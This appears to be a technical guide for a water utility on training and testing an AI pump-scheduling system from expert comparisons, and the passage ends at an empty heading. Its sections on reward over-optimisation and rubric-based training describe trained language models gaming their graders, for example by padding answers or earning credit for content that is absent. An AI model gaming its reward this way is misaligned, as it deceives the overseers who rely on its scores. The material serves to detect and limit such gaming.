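Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, compared language models with experts on five multiple-choice labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine, with 200 items each. The models were given the experts' own guidelines. Four standard models matched the experts' labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. All four scored above 83% on one legal task, but none scored above 47% on the other.

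Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all four averages slightly, and two models built for reasoning were rarely significantly better. Having three models discuss their answers helped and brought them to near-perfect agreement, although they still missed some correct answers that at least one of them had given at the start. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better, but the gap between the two legal tasks is a good reason to test a grader on the utility's own questions.

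In some settings, AI graders agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. A grader also doesn't get tired, and can apply the same wording to the five-thousandth pair as to the first. These advantages matter to a utility with 180 hours of expert time.

However, because AI graders are consistent, one that misreads a criterion may do so on every similar pair, and more labels will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. An engineer's misreading of a plot, by contrast, will mostly be cancelled out by other answers. The risk is greatest when the same language model, or a closely related one, both writes and grades the schedules. If that model underestimates how long a night crew needs to find a fault, it will write schedules with short reserves and then grade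 them highly.

A grader from another company helps less than one might hope. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested how well language models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two reasoning models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, agreed 89% of the time, although models in the test matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. If two models were each right 72% of the time and erred independently, they would agree on only 60% of yes-or-no questions. At 89% agreement, both must be wrong on more than a fifth of the items. Some of those may be errors in the human labels, since the raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. An older model trained on human judgements of this task did better than the general ones, so the utility's own reward model could also judge schedules better than its AI grader.

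Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used four language models to grade 2,400 answers to legal questions. Replacing the main grader with any of the others left 91.7% of the resulting preferences unchanged, but the researchers caution that this doesn't replace validation by legal experts. The preferred and rejected answers also differed systematically in length, which the graders' agreement could not reveal. Training on pairs of balanced length raised one reward model's accuracy from 66.0% to 84.9%.

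### How many pairs to audit and when to stop

Only the engineers can show whether the grader is good enough, so the utility needs an audit with a stopping rule set in advance. Suppose two engineers agree 71% of the time, which under the earlier assumptions means that each is right 82% of the time. If a grader is right with probability g and errs independently, it matches an engineer who is right with probability q at a rate of

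a = gq + (1 − g)(1 − q).

A grader as accurate as an engineer would match a single engineer on 71% of pairs. A match rate of 60% implies an accuracy of about 65%, which is too low to trust. The utility can therefore choose a cut-off that a grader with a true match rate of 71% would fall below less than 5% of the time, then calculate how often a grader with a true match rate of 60% would fall below it.

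| Pairs audited | Engineers' time | Stop if matches are at or below | Chance of catching a 60% grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 hours | 36 | 55% |
| 120 | 30 hours | 76 | 80% |
| 240 | 60 hours | 158 | 97% |

An audit of 120 pairs is a reasonable compromise. The purchasing plan already includes 120 random pairs in rounds two to four, so the audit needs no extra hours if the program draws those pairs from the ones the grader labels. Once the utility has measured its own engineers' agreement rate, it should use that rate in place of the 71%.

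The audit will arrive in batches of 60, 40 and 20, but the cut-offs in the table assume a single check at the end. Checking after every batch gives a good grader more chances to fail by bad luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that allows repeated checks. Its guarantees held in tests with graders that were biased, made highly correlated errors, or all failed together on about 8% of items. The guarantees require the audited items to be chosen at random, but they don't require the graders to be accurate.

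A grader can score well overall and still do badly on one kind of pair. Suppose 100 of the 120 pairs depend mainly on cost or pump starts, and the grader matches the engineers on 78 of them. On the other 20, which depend on recovery after a fault, it matches on 10, no better than chance. Its total is 88, well above the cut-off of 76. The utility should therefore audit recovery separately. With 40 random recovery pairs and a cut-off of 23, the audit would have an 87% chance of detecting a grader that guesses at random. It would take ten hours of work if all 40 pairs are in addition to the original 120.

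Engineers can also look for mistakes deliberately. *AURA* (2026) selects items for human review partly by how uncertain their labels are and how much they differ from items already checked. This should find more mistakes per hour than random sampling, but the utility must exclude these pairs from the match rate, as it must any actively selected pairs.

If the grader fails, the utility should stop using its labels, including those it gave since the last audit it passed, and refit the reward model without them. The engineers can then correct the rubric and test it on new pairs. If the grader fails only on recovery, the utility could still let it label pairs that differ in wear or hand-over, and leave the engineers to decide whether a night crew could recover in time. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) divides the work similarly, accepting AI ratings as a substitute where the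 criteria are well defined and errors do little harm, but keeping expert ratings as the standard for judgements such as safety.

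## Limiting how far a policy is optimised against the learned reward

Even a reward model built from good labels scores some schedules too high and others too low. These errors do little harm on a typical schedule. They matter much more when a program searches thousands of schedules for the highest score, because the schedules the model overrates tend to rank highest.

### Why a search for high scores finds the errors

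Suppose a schedule's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a schedule with proxy score s then has an expected true quality of

s × V_true / (V_true + V_error),

where V_true and V_error are the variances of the quality and the error. If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is error.

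Having few labels makes this worse by increasing the errors. For a simple reward model such as a weighted sum, the typical error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so having a quarter as many labels roughly doubles it. The table applies the formula to the best of N schedules, where true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Schedules searched | Proxy gain, error 1 | True gain, error 1 | Proxy gain, error 2 | True gain, error 2 |
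|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

With the larger error, the top-scoring schedule out of 1,000 scores much higher than the top-scoring one out of 100 did with the smaller error, but it is a worse schedule.

In this simple model, more searching still helps a little. True quality falls only if the errors grow as the search moves away from the schedules that people judged. Gao and colleagues expect that these growing errors caused most of the falls they measured. Their example is a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

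The same could happen with tank levels. If engineers usually preferred the schedule with the fuller tank, a weighted sum would keep raising the score as the tank filled, and training would favour keeping it full all day, which would let the water go stale. A reward tree gives every level above its last threshold the same score, so it would neither encourage nor penalise this. The Novartis chemists' reward model had a similar weakness, which led its generator to produce invalid molecules.

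### The curves measured in 2022

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more labels than people can affordably supply, so Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of these labels, optimised against them, and used the large model to measure the true reward. They found that the gain depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system:

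best-of-N: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain in true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of d² = 6.25 nats. By d = 5 the gain has fallen back to zero, although the proxy reward has risen throughout. If no two candidates tie, best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates.

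The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell. A larger starting system gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same true reward, so the utility can't use the same divergence limit for both. Adding a KL penalty didn't increase the true reward reached at a given divergence. Its effect was like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

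Reward models of every size also did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. This is a reason to avoid fine-tuning a language model on the engineers' 600 answers alone, but it doesn't rule out fitting a small tree to them. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons, so the utility can't use their curves to predict how far it can safely optimise a policy against a reward model trained on 600 comparisons.

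### How much gain the comparisons can support

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues gave a formula that includes the number of comparisons. They imagine a large collection of candidates whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each candidate suits any given situation with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons carry over from one situation to another. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the average gain over the starting system is at most

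σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

K limits the gain because very good candidates are rare. The starting system selects candidates without using their rewards, so its selections are average overall. In a normal distribution, candidates z standard deviations above average have a frequency of roughly e^(−z²/2). Concentrating the system's output on them takes about z²/2 nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The formal proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Choosing the t that minimises this bound gives the same limit.

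The limit from M comes from counting the judged candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M candidates, of which about 2pM suit tonight's situation. Because the rewards are independent, the data give no information about any other candidate, so the system can expect only an average reward from those. At most, it can pick the best of the 2pM judged candidates. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average, which gives the second limit. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an unjudged candidate.

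| Comparisons | Largest gain if p = 1 | Largest gain if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 2.26σ |
| 6,000 | 4.33σ | 3.10σ |
| 60,000 | 4.84σ | 3.77σ |

These figures assume that K is large enough not to matter. More comparisons bring diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 6,000 raises √log M, the term that drives the result, by only about 17%. Better carry-over can help far more, since at p = 0.01 the utility would need 60,000 comparisons to match the limit for 600 at p = 1.

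Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K close to log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves possible gains unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For 600 comparisons, the budget is 6.4 nats if p = 1, which allows about 1,600 candidates with best-of-N, and 1.8 nats if p = 0.01, which allows about 15.

The formula is an upper bound, and it doesn't predict a fall in true reward beyond the budget. The researchers also prove that some reward model can come within a constant factor of this bound. This model keeps its gain however large K becomes, because it uses the best possible estimate of each reward, which treats unjudged candidates as average. True reward falls when real reward models mistakenly give some unjudged candidates high scores. The guarantee also requires p to be at least about 0.12 when M is 600, so it doesn't apply at p = 0.01.

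The assumption that rewards are independent is the least realistic part for pumps. If a reward tree learns that a reserve under three hours is too short, it has learned something about every schedule, including those nobody judged. The ceiling is therefore not a strict limit for the utility. The advice to grow the budget with the logarithm of the data is more useful than the exact figures.

### The experiment behind the formula

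Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on chat answers. They collected between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from the 70-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for people, and fitted reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N or reweighting reached at any level of optimisation.

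A curve of the form a + b√log M fitted these peaks closely, with an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.95 to 0.99. In the main test R² was 0.992, against 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. A curve in log M reached 0.990, so the smallest reward model's results don't distinguish √log M from log M. For the larger models, √log M fitted better when the labels had no noise. The fit remained good when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

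The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and did not train a policy. They found each peak using the true reward, which the utility can't observe. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The utility will spread its 600 comparisons over many evenings, so its learned reward may generalise better.

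### How training exploits a rubric

A rubric score from an AI grader is also a proxy reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions, using one AI model to grade its answers against a rubric. Three stronger AI models then regraded the answers. The researchers counted the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check but that all three stronger models rejected.

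With a weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving credit when only part of a criterion was met, treating something unstated as stated, and accepting an answer that was only roughly on topic. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450.

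In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited and deleted the content that earned the credit. Two AI graders still gave the credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases. A grader like this might credit a pump schedule because its written justification claims a "robust reserve" that the schedule doesn't have. The utility can avoid some of these errors by giving the grader simulator results instead of the justification.

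A better grader doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong grader, AI judges using the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Although the judges were all AI models, the researchers found that they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

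### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy, used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is to remove a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the score. All answers to a given prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable.

When training used all the grading criteria, a stronger AI judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

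Dropout barely changed the peak score in medicine, which was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have worked at least as well as training to the end with dropout. Dropout mainly reduces how far the score falls when training runs too long. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

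Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50% and gave better results. The researchers always kept at least three criteria, and the utility's rubric has only four, so under the same rule at most one could be dropped.

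### Grouping criteria that belong together

Adding up rubric criteria can favour a bad answer, just as a weighted sum can favour an unsafe schedule, because gains on some criteria can offset a serious failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on medical rubrics whose criteria were added up. The model's score for covering the rubric's points rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, on criteria that physicians had written and the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to pile up easy advice. In one answer, the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

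The researchers then grouped the criteria by stage of care and gave credit for a group only when the answer met all of them. They also gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Appropriateness rose to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was 34.9 when they grouped the original criteria without rewording them, and only 27.1 when they halved the permitted length of the answers, so length alone didn't cause the improvement.

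On the pump rubric from the previous section, schedule P scored 0.6 and Q scored 0.7, although P's reserve ran out before the crew could restart a pump. Suppose a criterion now passes with a score of 1 or 2, and the utility groups recovery with hand-over because the night crew depends on both. A schedule must pass both to earn the group's 0.6 of the weight, so a tidy hand-over can no longer make up for a short reserve. P fails the group and drops to 0.4, while Q passes everything and scores 1.0.

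Grouping did not stop over-optimisation. The medical model's appropriateness still ended well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI model, rather than physicians, applied the physicians' criteria. In a repeat of the experiment, simple addition cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was so strong that the model learned little.

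### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The utility can also make the reward model itself harder to exploit by using an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that score the same schedule. A large spread between their scores suggests that the score may be wrong. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine the scores: take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they give a schedule less than its average score when the models' scores differ.

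| Schedule | Scores from four reward models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Y | 4.5, 3.0, 0.5, 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Z | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

In these invented scores, Y has a higher average than X because of one very high score, but X ranks above Y under both pessimistic rules. Suppose Z is the schedule that keeps the tank full until the water goes stale, and no engineer has compared schedules for staleness. All four models overrate Z, so it ranks first under every rule.

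Pessimism has theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a system trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right candidates. The practical evidence is more mixed. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles are more robust when their members were pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even separately pretrained ensembles fail when every member makes the same mistake. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

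The utility already fits several reward models to choose which pairs experts should compare, so using them as an ensemble takes almost no extra work. But trees fitted to different samples of the same 600 answers will share many errors. Adding a weighted sum and a model pretrained on simulator runs would probably give more useful disagreement. Before combining the models, the utility should shift each one's scores so that the starting system's schedules average zero, and put the scores on a common scale. Otherwise the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest zero point.

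Another check is to measure how far a schedule lies from those the engineers judged. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes earlier work that estimates uncertainty from the similarity between new outputs and the reward model's training data. With 20 measurements per schedule, a program could easily flag any schedule with a measurement outside the range in the comparisons. Both checks will sometimes reject a good schedule just because it is unusual, so an engineer should look at a few of the rejects.

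### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training at the right moment would avoid much of this damage, but the proxy reward usually keeps rising past that moment, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. With the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the training reward peaked at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had stopped improving.

The researchers found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. A small difference means that the model already writes much as it would with the rubric. Across four runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The utility could try this if it trains on a rubric. But the signal depends on the rubric, so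 it probably can't reveal that training is damaging something the rubric never mentions, and someone has to look at the schedules to check for that.

### Fresh labels on the system's own schedules

Training shifts the system towards schedules that the reward model hasn't seen, so each round needs new comparisons to correct the model's scores for those schedules. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle using a larger reward model, instead of people, to make the comparisons.

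Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If k rounds share the same total distance d equally, the true reward rises by an extra

β d log k.

Four rounds would add 1.39βd compared with one. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. They reason that fresh labels reduce the damage from moving towards outputs unlike those already labelled, but don't remove the ordinary noise in the scores.

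Some evidence suggests that the timing of corrections matters too. Fan and Yoon had AI models revise a medical rubric during training in response to the system's latest answers. Training raised the system's benchmark score from 8.8 to 13.0. Retraining from the start with the final rubric throughout raised it to only 9.0. They ran each version once, but the gap fits the idea that a system needs different corrections at different stages.

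### A stopping rule for the pump schedules

The utility's plan already spreads its 600 comparisons over four rounds, so the utility can combine a divergence budget with regular checks by the engineers. It first needs a value for p, which a programmer can estimate by running the judged schedules through the simulator for several new evenings and counting how many pass every check. If about 12 of 1,200 pass on a typical evening, p is about 0.01. This estimate is cautious because it ignores what the reward model learns about schedules that nobody judged.

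The rule then works as follows:

1. After each round, refit the reward models to all the answers so far and train the system using the lowest of their scores. Keep the simulator's hard limits in place.
2. Stop that round's training when the divergence from the original system reaches log(pM), and save the result as a new version.
3. In the next round, use the random pairs to compare the new version with the previous one. Each pair contains one schedule from each version for the same evening, and the form hides which is which.
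4. Keep the new version only if it wins often enough, counting ties as losses. Otherwise go back to the previous version and stop optimising.
5. Pause at any point if the engineers would accept fewer of the new schedules in service, or if two of them raise an objection that nobody had raised before.

| Version trained after | Comparisons | Divergence limit | Best-of-N with the same limit | Wins needed in the next round |
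|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 240 | 0.9 nats | 5 candidates | 37 of 60 |
| Round 2 | 420 | 1.4 nats | 10 candidates | 26 of 40 |
| Round 3 | 540 | 1.7 nats | 13 candidates | 14 of 20 |
| Round 4 | 600 | 1.8 nats | 15 candidates | No pairs left |

A new version that is no better than the old one has about a 5% chance of passing each check. A version whose schedules engineers prefer 70% of the time would pass the first check about 94% of the time, the second about 81% and the third about 61%. The rule will sometimes reject a real improvement, particularly in the last rounds. This loses little, because under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, raising the divergence from 1.4 to 1.8 nats increases the largest possible gain only from about 1.7σ to 1.9σ.

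No comparisons remain to check a version trained after the fourth round. Unless the utility can find another 15 hours of engineers' time for 60 more pairs, it should keep the last version that passed, even if a later one has a higher score.

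## Testing the trained policy before it goes into service

By the end of training, the utility's system produces schedules that score highly on the reward model, but those scores are almost no evidence that the schedules are fit for use. A result supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. Training raises the score whether the schedules improve or the reward model merely overrates them, so the utility would see a high score either way.

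Asking the engineers who supplied the training labels is better, but the system has learned their shared habits too, so they will tend to approve of schedules that follow those habits. The utility therefore also needs judges whose answers were not used to train the reward model.

### What it costs to hold two engineers back

Suppose the utility decides from the start not to train on judgements from two of its six engineers. These two still judge the 20 shared pairs, because those pairs aren't used for training, but they read the agreed definitions instead of joining the calibration discussion. Each engineer has 100 judgements left after the shared pairs.

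| | All six train | Four train, two test |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 600 | 400 |
| Typical error of a simple reward model | 1 | 1.22 |
| True gain from the best of 100 schedules | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Judgements left for independent testing | 0 | 200 |

Holding back two of the six engineers for testing increases the error by a factor of √(600/400). By the formula given earlier for searching with an imperfect score, the utility loses about a tenth of the gain. Its checks between training rounds also shrink by a third. Losing the two engineers' knowledge from the training labels could be worse. If only one engineer knows about the bad bearing in pump 3, that engineer has to supply training labels. The utility should therefore hold back one maintenance engineer and one operations engineer whose specialisms the other four cover.

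In return it gets 50 hours of independent judgement, worth $6,000 at the earlier rate. It could spend five hours on choosing stress cases, 30 on blind comparisons and 15 on reviewing schedules during a live trial. These judgements show fairly precisely what two people think, but only roughly what engineers in general would, so a third judge from another utility would still be useful.

Another option is to fit the reward model six times, each time leaving out one engineer's answers and predicting them. This shows whether the model can predict the answers of an engineer it wasn't trained on, and it keeps all 600 pairs for training the final model. But because the final model trains on every engineer's answers, none of them can serve as an independent judge of the finished schedules.

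### Five tests, with the riskiest last

Only the last of these tests affects customers. The thresholds are invented, and the utility should fix its own before it sees any results.

| Test | What happens | Result that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen days | The system writes schedules for 300 past days kept out of training | A schedule breaks a limit under the demand that actually occurred, on a day when the current schedule didn't |
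| Stress cases | The simulator stops a pump on 300 random evenings | The tank reaches 3 metres before a crew could restart a pump, in a case that the current schedule survives |
| Blind comparison | The two held-back engineers compare new and current schedules on 120 evenings | The new schedule wins fewer than 70 times, or the engineers would refuse it in service more often than the current one |
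| Running alongside operators | The system receives live data for 90 evenings but controls nothing | A schedule arrives late, relies on wrong data, or contains something the duty engineer would have had to stop |
| Limited use | The system runs the pumps on mild weeknights | The tank falls below 3.3 metres, or the duty engineer overrides more than one schedule in ten |

After a failure, the utility repairs the system and starts again from the top of the table, using new situations.

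### Unseen days and the accuracy of the simulator

Simulated test results are only as reliable as the simulator that produces them. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) show how to examine a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulator that mirrors the real system and uses its data. They use an assurance case, which breaks down the claim that the simulator is accurate enough for its intended uses into smaller claims and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. They don't yet claim that their simulator has met this standard.

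The utility can start by replaying past schedules in the simulator and comparing the simulated tank levels with the recorded ones. If the simulator is sometimes wrong by 0.2 metres, a schedule with a simulated low of 3.1 metres could still break the 3-metre limit, so the test should require a simulated low of at least 3.2 metres.

The test days should also include unfamiliar kinds of day. In *Agentic Wireless Optimization*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) had a language model develop a program for aiming radio signals, using 24 simulated sets of radio conditions. They rightly fixed the program before testing it on 96 new sets, but these came from the same 12 network configurations, so the test is weak evidence of how the program would perform on unfamiliar ones. The utility should keep back a whole holiday weekend or cold spell for testing, as well as random dates.

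### How much the same model varies between runs

A language model can write a different schedule each time it receives the same request. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order or produce. Deliveries take time, and both surplus stock and unfilled orders cost money. In each of 30 runs with identical demand and instructions, a language model played all four roles for 25 simulated weeks.

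| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The simulator calculated the costs, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the same firm's decisions in the same week of other games. No human raters took part in the training. The researchers trained on random demand and tested on the game's standard pattern, so the improvement carried over to demand the model hadn't trained on. Training halved the relative variation and cut the cost of the worst run by more than half, but the worst run still cost 42% more than the average.

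The spending limit reduced the model's variation about as much as training did, although average costs stayed higher. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order didn't reduce the variation, which Long and colleagues attribute to the lack of a stable ordering rule. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs gave worse results than no training.

Differences between runs also grew over the weeks, because each order changed the stock available for later orders. Pump schedules affect later ones in the same way, since tonight's schedule sets tomorrow's starting tank level. The utility should therefore simulate several weeks in a row, repeat each run about 30 times, and look at the worst runs as well as the average.

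### Stress cases and the arithmetic of rare failures

As noted earlier, a system that fails with probability p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 300 trials, p is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

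| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | For a schedule used every day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 failures a year |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.6 failures a year |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.7 failures a year |
| 11,000 | 0.03% | 1 failure in ten years |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to the Beer Game: after 30 runs, it is still possible that nearly one run in ten would cost more than the worst one observed.

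The trials have to be independent. Ten schedules for the same heatwave share its weather, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent trials. More runs won't reveal a fault that the simulator doesn't model, such as a sticking valve.

Stress cases make much better use of 300 trials. Suppose a pump fails in the evening about twice a year, and the new schedules cope with 300 random evening failures. The 1% limit then applies to only two events a year, so this cause would produce at most 0.02 bad outcomes a year, or one in 50 years. This assumes that evening failures do happen about twice a year and that the simulated failures resemble real ones. Cases that the held-back engineers pick by hand can reveal situations missing from the random draw, but they don't count towards the 300.

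### Blind comparison with current practice

For each of 120 evenings, a held-back engineer compares the system's schedule with the one the utility would otherwise have run. The form doesn't show which is which, and the utility leaves out evenings the engineer remembers planning. Ties count as losses. A system no better than current practice would have about a 4% chance of winning 70 or more comparisons, while a system whose schedules engineers prefer 65% of the time would have about a 95% chance.

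As with the audit of the AI grader, a good total can hide a weakness in one kind of case. The utility should therefore also check the results for each type of evening separately and follow up every schedule that an engineer would refuse to run.

### An exam for air traffic control agents

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which professional judges assess AI agents. It is adapted from the assessment that new controllers face at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Human trainees take a five-month course with about 30 practice exercises on a simulator, then an exam on exercises they haven't seen. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which requirements should apply to a machine.

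The study tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews, instructors' comments and training material. Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet its safety requirements. Neither agent learned from human comparisons, so the study is evidence about testing rather than reward models.

Each agent controlled traffic in three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each, in a fictional piece of airspace. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded four competencies on a four-point scale from "fully achieved" to "not achieved":

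- **Safety:** keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, in a way that holds even if the controller gives no further instructions.
- **Controlling:** giving timely instructions that suit each aircraft and keep traffic moving.
- **Planning:** spotting conflicts early and preparing for them.
- **Coordination:** handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed.

The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees must also pass. A separate certified assessor read the reports and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. Candidates rarely fail for an isolated error but can fail for a pattern of errors, and they must be satisfactory in every competency.

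| Rated satisfactory? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. The safety comments are the most useful part for the utility. In the quoted comments, neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. The assessor still found that Falcon had not ensured safety in several situations, and that Hawk had given one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure separation. A program that counted only breaches of the minimum distance would have found no problems. The equivalent in a water network is a tank that stays above 3 metres only because no pump happened to fail.

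The developers also learned what to fix from the written reports. In January, the assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their agreed exit levels. The developers revised Hawk, and in August every aircraft reached its level. But the August exam appears to have used the same three exercises, after the developers had read detailed reports on them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

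In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air traffic industry's trade body, CANSO, project leader Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason for the early failures. The developers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon blames processing power rather than the agent's method. He may be right, but a controller that is too slow to plan properly is still unfit for service. The utility should test its system on the computers it will use in service and under the same deadlines.

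Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors grade consistently by having at least seven of them independently score 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole panel, was 0.64, but this adds little because a correlation of 0.59 among seven raters already implies a W of about 0.65. The researchers call the agreement strong, but the instructors still disagreed enough to justify several reports and a separate assessor. They were as consistent about agents as about trainees.

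The researchers also replayed trainees' recorded instructions in their own simulator and compared the flight paths with those from the training college. Instructors suggested a tolerance of half the minimum separation. Depending on the exercise, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within it, and the researchers checked the others by hand. This shows that the agents faced nearly the same exam as the trainees. The college's paths were also simulated, however, so the comparison doesn't show how closely either simulator matches real traffic.

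### Running alongside operators without control

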